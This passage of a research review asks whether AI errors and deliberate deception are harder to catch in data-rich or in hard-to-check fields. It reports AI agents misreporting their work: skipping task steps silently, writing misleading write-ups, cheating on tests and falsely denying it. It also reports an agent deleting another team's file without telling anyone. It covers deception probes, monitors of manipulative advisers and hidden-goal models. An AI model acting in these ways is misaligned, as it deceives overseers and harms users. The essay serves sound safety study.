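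The comparison was less reliable when a model was right and the experts were wrong. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers as errors. When they consulted the experts who had written the problems, they found that the original solutions contained subtle mistakes and Astra's answers were correct.

Similar mistakes affect other tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-written problems. Of 98 questions that a model had apparently failed, the auditors attributed 86 to a faulty question or official answer, four to the grading and eight to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The auditors also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a condensed matter physics benchmark.

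As models improve, a larger share of these disagreements will come from the checker's errors. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model is wrong on 2%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 7% of questions, and the key will be wrong in about 70% of those cases, so a reviewer who always trusted the key would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Physicists can settle such a disagreement by redoing the calculation, but advisers with conflicting business plans have no equivalent procedure.

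Other parts of physics are harder to check. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending physics research, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. Calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, but conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. Running a program can expose an arithmetic mistake, but it may not show that the model started from the wrong equation. These figures don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, but they suggest that as tools improve, conceptual mistakes may make up a larger share of the errors left for reviewers to find.

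Whether a problem is worthwhile is even harder to check. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to propose new problems focus too much on details that physicists may find uninteresting, but they had no way to measure this.

### New proofs and the people who submit them

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example of work that people can verify without trusting its author. Chandra and colleagues cite two major results from 2026 that AI agents proved, both of which have formal proofs. One shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The other shows that a random network on a grid has no infinite connected cluster at the exact threshold above which one appears. Some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. The proof checker Lean can check a formal proof as reliably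 for them as for a professor, provided someone qualified has confirmed what the formal statement means.

Training data for these proofs was scarce only in the sense that no document contained the finished proofs. The agents could still draw on abundant mathematical text. There is less evidence on rare programming languages. FrontierCode covers three times as many languages as SWE-bench Pro, an older benchmark, but Lu and colleagues don't give scores by language.

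In *FindTheFlaws*, experts identified errors much more reliably in Lojban, a language with little text but explicit grammatical rules, than in law. That fits the explanation that ease of checking matters more, although experts did almost as well in surgery, which has no such rules.

A correct proof can still be unimportant, and the people who submit it may not understand it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has tried to address this in its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that work done almost entirely by AI and comparable to papers at major conferences in the field is becoming more common.

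STOC's new rules limit each author to five papers, which must be public and carry the authors' names. The *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI. At least one author must also appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The video lets reviewers check the author's understanding as well as the paper. An author who can't explain a crucial step may never have examined it. But someone can also clearly and sincerely explain a wrong proof, or submit a correct one that nobody yet understands. The conference describes its policies as experiments and has no results from them yet.

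Reviewers also have limited time. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Even if each paper had only one reader, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 to read. Lean could reduce the work of checking formal proofs, but reviewers would still have to judge whether each result was important.

### Why safety research may be especially hard to check

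Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation would help assess the next, and the result would be an estimate of the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it, and argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong:

1. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it causes harm. Researchers must use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it shows.
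2. Human judgement about this evidence is systematically flawed. People and agents trained on human feedback will therefore make errors that reviewers overlook.
3. Such errors are likely to be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
4. Later experiments expose mistakes in most sciences, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

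One of their reasons for the third step is that training on human approval can make a model's errors harder for people to notice, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

AI mistakes may also look unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to check for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. This is weaker support for the argument, because being unfamiliar may make some mistakes easier to notice.

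Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, as models' overlapping wrong answers suggest. Shared mistakes can ruin an overall assessment even if each piece of research is reasonable. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a hidden goal, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system has no hidden goal. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the chance of a hidden goal is about 5%, roughly 50 times as high.

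Agents could also produce more research than people can review carefully, which the rise in STOC submissions makes plausible. They might eventually use arguments that people cannot follow, though this is a prediction about future systems.

These problems could arise whether or not a field has plentiful training text. Alignment is a young field with a fairly small literature, so if the density argument is right, errors in alignment work should be easier to find than errors in common programming. Bowkis and colleagues predict the alignment errors will be hard to find, but do not measure how often reviewers miss them. They also acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch.

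Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes some of these errors from experience. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult tasks. He thought models were improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially when it was hard to check.

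For example, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. These were typically difficult and hard to test with a program. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. He also used other AI instances as reviewers. They did reasonably well on simple cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

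Greenblatt attributes these problems mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during post-training. His evidence is personal experience, without counts, and his tasks were harder than most people's. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the exact behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar problems to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a program can't check the work.

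### How much safety research people can check

One reply is that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments. For instance, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and count how often a detection method finds it. People have evaluated experiments in physics and biology well, and companies that want to automate those sciences have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation. AI agents that did experimental work well could then help test ways of reviewing theoretical work, for example by planting errors in papers and measuring which methods find them.

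Bowkis and colleagues respond that even experiments that look easy to check involve many judgements. Someone testing a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. Reviewers can often confirm a flaw that someone points out, but they can't easily rule out other important flaws.

The history of science gives some support to both sides. Many 19th-century physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Experiment and theory corrected the mistake, but the correction took decades, which might be too long if people were relying on a faulty safety assessment.

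Scarce data and poor evaluation are separate obstacles. A young field has few examples of good work for a model to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and more of either would help. But where people can't tell good work from bad, more examples may only teach a model to write what people find convincing. Philosophy has plenty of text but poor means of evaluation. Alignment theory has both problems, so if models do badly at it, that alone won't show whether scarce data or poor evaluation is responsible.

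Miss rates are also hard to measure in such fields, because counting missed errors requires someone to know where they are. Most studies therefore use questions with known answers, so the right-hand column of the table has the least evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge reliably but novices can't, then testing whether a method helps the novices. They also suggest using completed research projects whose results appeared after the model was trained.

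### Separating the two explanations

Data density and checkability tend to go together. When a program can check an answer, developers can use the result as a reward in post-training and generate many correct examples to train on. Popular programming languages have more text, more ready-made tests and more qualified reviewers. A comparison between Python and a rare language would therefore combine differences in pretraining, post-training and checking.

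Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training on checkable tasks will make models reliable on the tasks that are hardest to judge. Models have become good at some tasks that lack exact criteria, such as writing, but people can give fairly reliable feedback on ordinary writing. That success may not carry over to questions where human feedback is often wrong.

Ease of checking and training data are easier to separate when a study changes only one of them. Ghafouri varied only the evidence the judges saw, and the judges' performance changed greatly. In Zhu and colleagues' study, human oversight and fixed code together left about the same share of failures for the most and least familiar datasets. The studies are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that access to evidence can matter a lot even where familiarity makes little difference.

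An experiment could vary both the amount of training data and the ease of checking. Researchers could invent two programming languages with the same structure but different vocabulary, then train an open model on many programs in one and few in the other. Reviewers would look for errors in the model's programs in both languages, but only half the reviewers could run the code. The researchers would choose programs with similar kinds of errors, so that one language's mistakes were not simply more obvious.

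Suppose reviewers look for errors in AI-written code in two languages, one with more training data than the other. Reviewers who can't run the code miss 60% of the errors in the language with more training data and 45% in the other, while those who can run it miss 10% in both. More training data would then make errors harder to find, but only for reviewers who couldn't run the code.

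## Where deliberate deception would be hardest to find

Step 3 of the density argument extends it from honest mistakes to deliberate deception, although the two can be hard to tell apart.

### Three causes of the same false sentence

Suppose a model summarises a drug trial and writes that the drug has no serious side effects, although the trial found some. This could be an error, such as confusing the drug with a better-known one. It could also result from training on human ratings. If raters preferred short, confident summaries, the model may have learned to leave out complications without trying to influence this particular reader. The statement would be deliberate deception if the model read the figures correctly and wrote it to get the reader to approve the drug.

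Only the third case is deliberate deception, and it is hard to prove. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may repeat it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and, for most families, found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

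A reviewer who compares the summary with the trial results would catch the false sentence whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Intent matters because it changes where false sentences occur.

### Why the highest miss rate matters

Honest errors occur mostly where a model is weak, but a deceptive model could choose where to make false statements. In an invented example, reviewers miss 60% of false statements in a data-rich field and 30% in a data-poor one. An honest model makes 10 false statements in the data-rich field and 90 in the data-poor one, so reviewers miss 33 of the 100 (6 + 27). If a deceptive model made all 100 in the data-rich field, reviewers would miss 60.

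When errors are unintentional, a low error rate can offset a high miss rate, because the rate of undetected errors is the product of the two. A low error rate doesn't protect against deliberate deception, because the model controls how many false statements it makes. Deception would therefore be hardest to find in whichever field, data-rich or data-poor, has the higher miss rate, even if the difference is small.

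Deliberate deception also changes which improvements to review are most useful. If reviewers missed 10% of errors in the data-poor field instead of 30%, the honest model's undetected errors would fall from 33 to 15, but reviewers would be no better at catching deception in the data-rich field.

Real models would have less freedom than this. They mostly answer the questions people ask, and they may lack information about where review is weakest. A false date in film trivia could go unnoticed without achieving anything. A deception that depends on several false statements is also more likely to fail. If reviewers independently miss each false statement 60% of the time, they would miss all five in a set about 8% of the time.

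### Whether plentiful text would help a deceiver

Dense training data should help a model deceive for two main reasons. A model trained on a lot of text about a subject can surround a false statement with accurate detail and match what specialists expect to see. It can also answer more questions correctly, so there are more on which it could deliberately give a false answer. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly about ten times as often for the most popular people as for the least popular. But well-documented fields also have more independent sources to check against and more readers who know the subject.

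Persuasion experiments test parts of both cases, but persuasion is not deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them.

There is good evidence that detail persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including professional canvassers and elite debaters. The AI moved participants' views on policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

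Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Participants gave an overall impression and did not check individual claims, so this figure doesn't show what share of false claims they missed.

Details can persuade without being false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 707 political issues, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims. Telling another model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information made it slightly less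 accurate and no more persuasive.

It is less clear that a model needs dense data to produce the detail. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, but the researchers did not compare the issues by how much had been written about each. Models can also invent convincing detail about things that don't exist, as Jung and Gonen showed with made-up terms.

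Little direct evidence supports the premise about knowing what reviewers expect. In the 2025 study, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. But that information was about one individual, whereas training text would mostly teach a model the habits and standards of a profession.

Hidden persuasion may work less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation, though this could just be because the topic rarely came up. The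 covert chatbot hid its purpose, which brings the experiment closer to deception, but the result measures changes in opinion, not whether users noticed.

### Whether knowledgeable readers and good sources help

Knowing a subject seems to give people some protection. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the AI's advantage was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and it reflects the AI's advantage over human persuaders, not how well participants resisted false claims.

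Independent sources help only if the reader sees them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, even though well-known conspiracy theories usually have plenty of published rebuttals. Corrections shown afterwards reversed the increase in belief. A data-rich field may therefore protect people better in a formal review, where they look things up, than in an ordinary conversation.

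The kind of decision may matter too. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, people without help made the choice that served this goal 65% of the time. This fell to 30% when a second AI monitored the conversation and warned them about manipulation. Some people might have made the same choice without any manipulation, so these figures are not miss rates either.

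The warnings reduced the adviser's success by 45 points when people chose an investment fund, 39 when they set file permissions, 38 when they chose a business strategy and 19 when they hired someone. Participants could compare the funds' payoff probabilities and fees, while choosing between job candidates took more judgement. The smaller reduction for hiring fits the view that ease of checking matters more than training data, but it could be due to chance.

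### Lie detectors on different subjects

Researchers also look for lies in a model's internal states. If a detector trained on one subject failed on others, a model's lies would be harder to catch on subjects missing from the detector's training. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small model's lies about geography, science or history, then tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six comparisons gave a perfect AUROC of 1. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and the probes may have learned to recognise the shared template used to produce the lies. The test also did not include a data-poor subject, since country capitals and chemical symbols are well documented.

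Detectors have more trouble when the kind of dishonesty changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes worked well across five types of true and false statement, but a probe trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not work on those statements. Probes transferred better between the two in models without chatbot post-training, which suggests that this training can lead a model to represent sycophancy separately from other falsehoods. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them.

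Lies can also be harder to detect when a model has been trained to tell them than when it has been instructed to. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors first on models they had told to lie, then on 13 models they had trained to hide particular behaviours, such as inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

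These tests provide little evidence about data density. For the instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues used only trivia questions the model could answer correctly, which probably excluded most obscure facts. The trained models lied about their own behaviour, such as whether they had deliberately invented a citation. Public text about a subject doesn't record what a model did in a particular conversation, so a reviewer would need a record of the model's actions.

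### How often agents cheat

Cheating by AI agents is closer to everyday use than these laboratory lies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal reports December 2026 rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, with Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% having a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

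Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google presumably trained its two models on much of the same public text, so the difference between them probably comes more from post-training or other design choices than from data density. Persuasiveness also doesn't reliably predict cheating. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs. The two studies tested different versions of the models.

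Published cheating rates measure how often models cheat, but not how many cases reviewers would miss. If reviewers missed every case of cheating by Astra, 0.8% of its runs would contain undetected cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash would exceed that rate if reviewers missed more than about 1.3% of its cheating.

The rates depend on detection. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating show what its tool detected and may leave out some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by building known loopholes into tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Comparing reviewers' verdicts with the program's record would show how often reviewers miss cheating, at least when it involves the planted loopholes.

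An agent can cheat without deceiving anyone if it takes a forbidden shortcut openly. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability tests. The five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked them about it. The institute cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive, but a false denial is closer to a lie than the shortcut is.

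None of these studies measured how the detection of deception changes with data density, and no published study seems to have done so. Cheang and colleagues compared subjects of differing popularity, but they studied mistakes rather than deception. A comparable study of deception would need to test lies about both famous and obscure subjects, and only in cases where the model demonstrably knows the truth.
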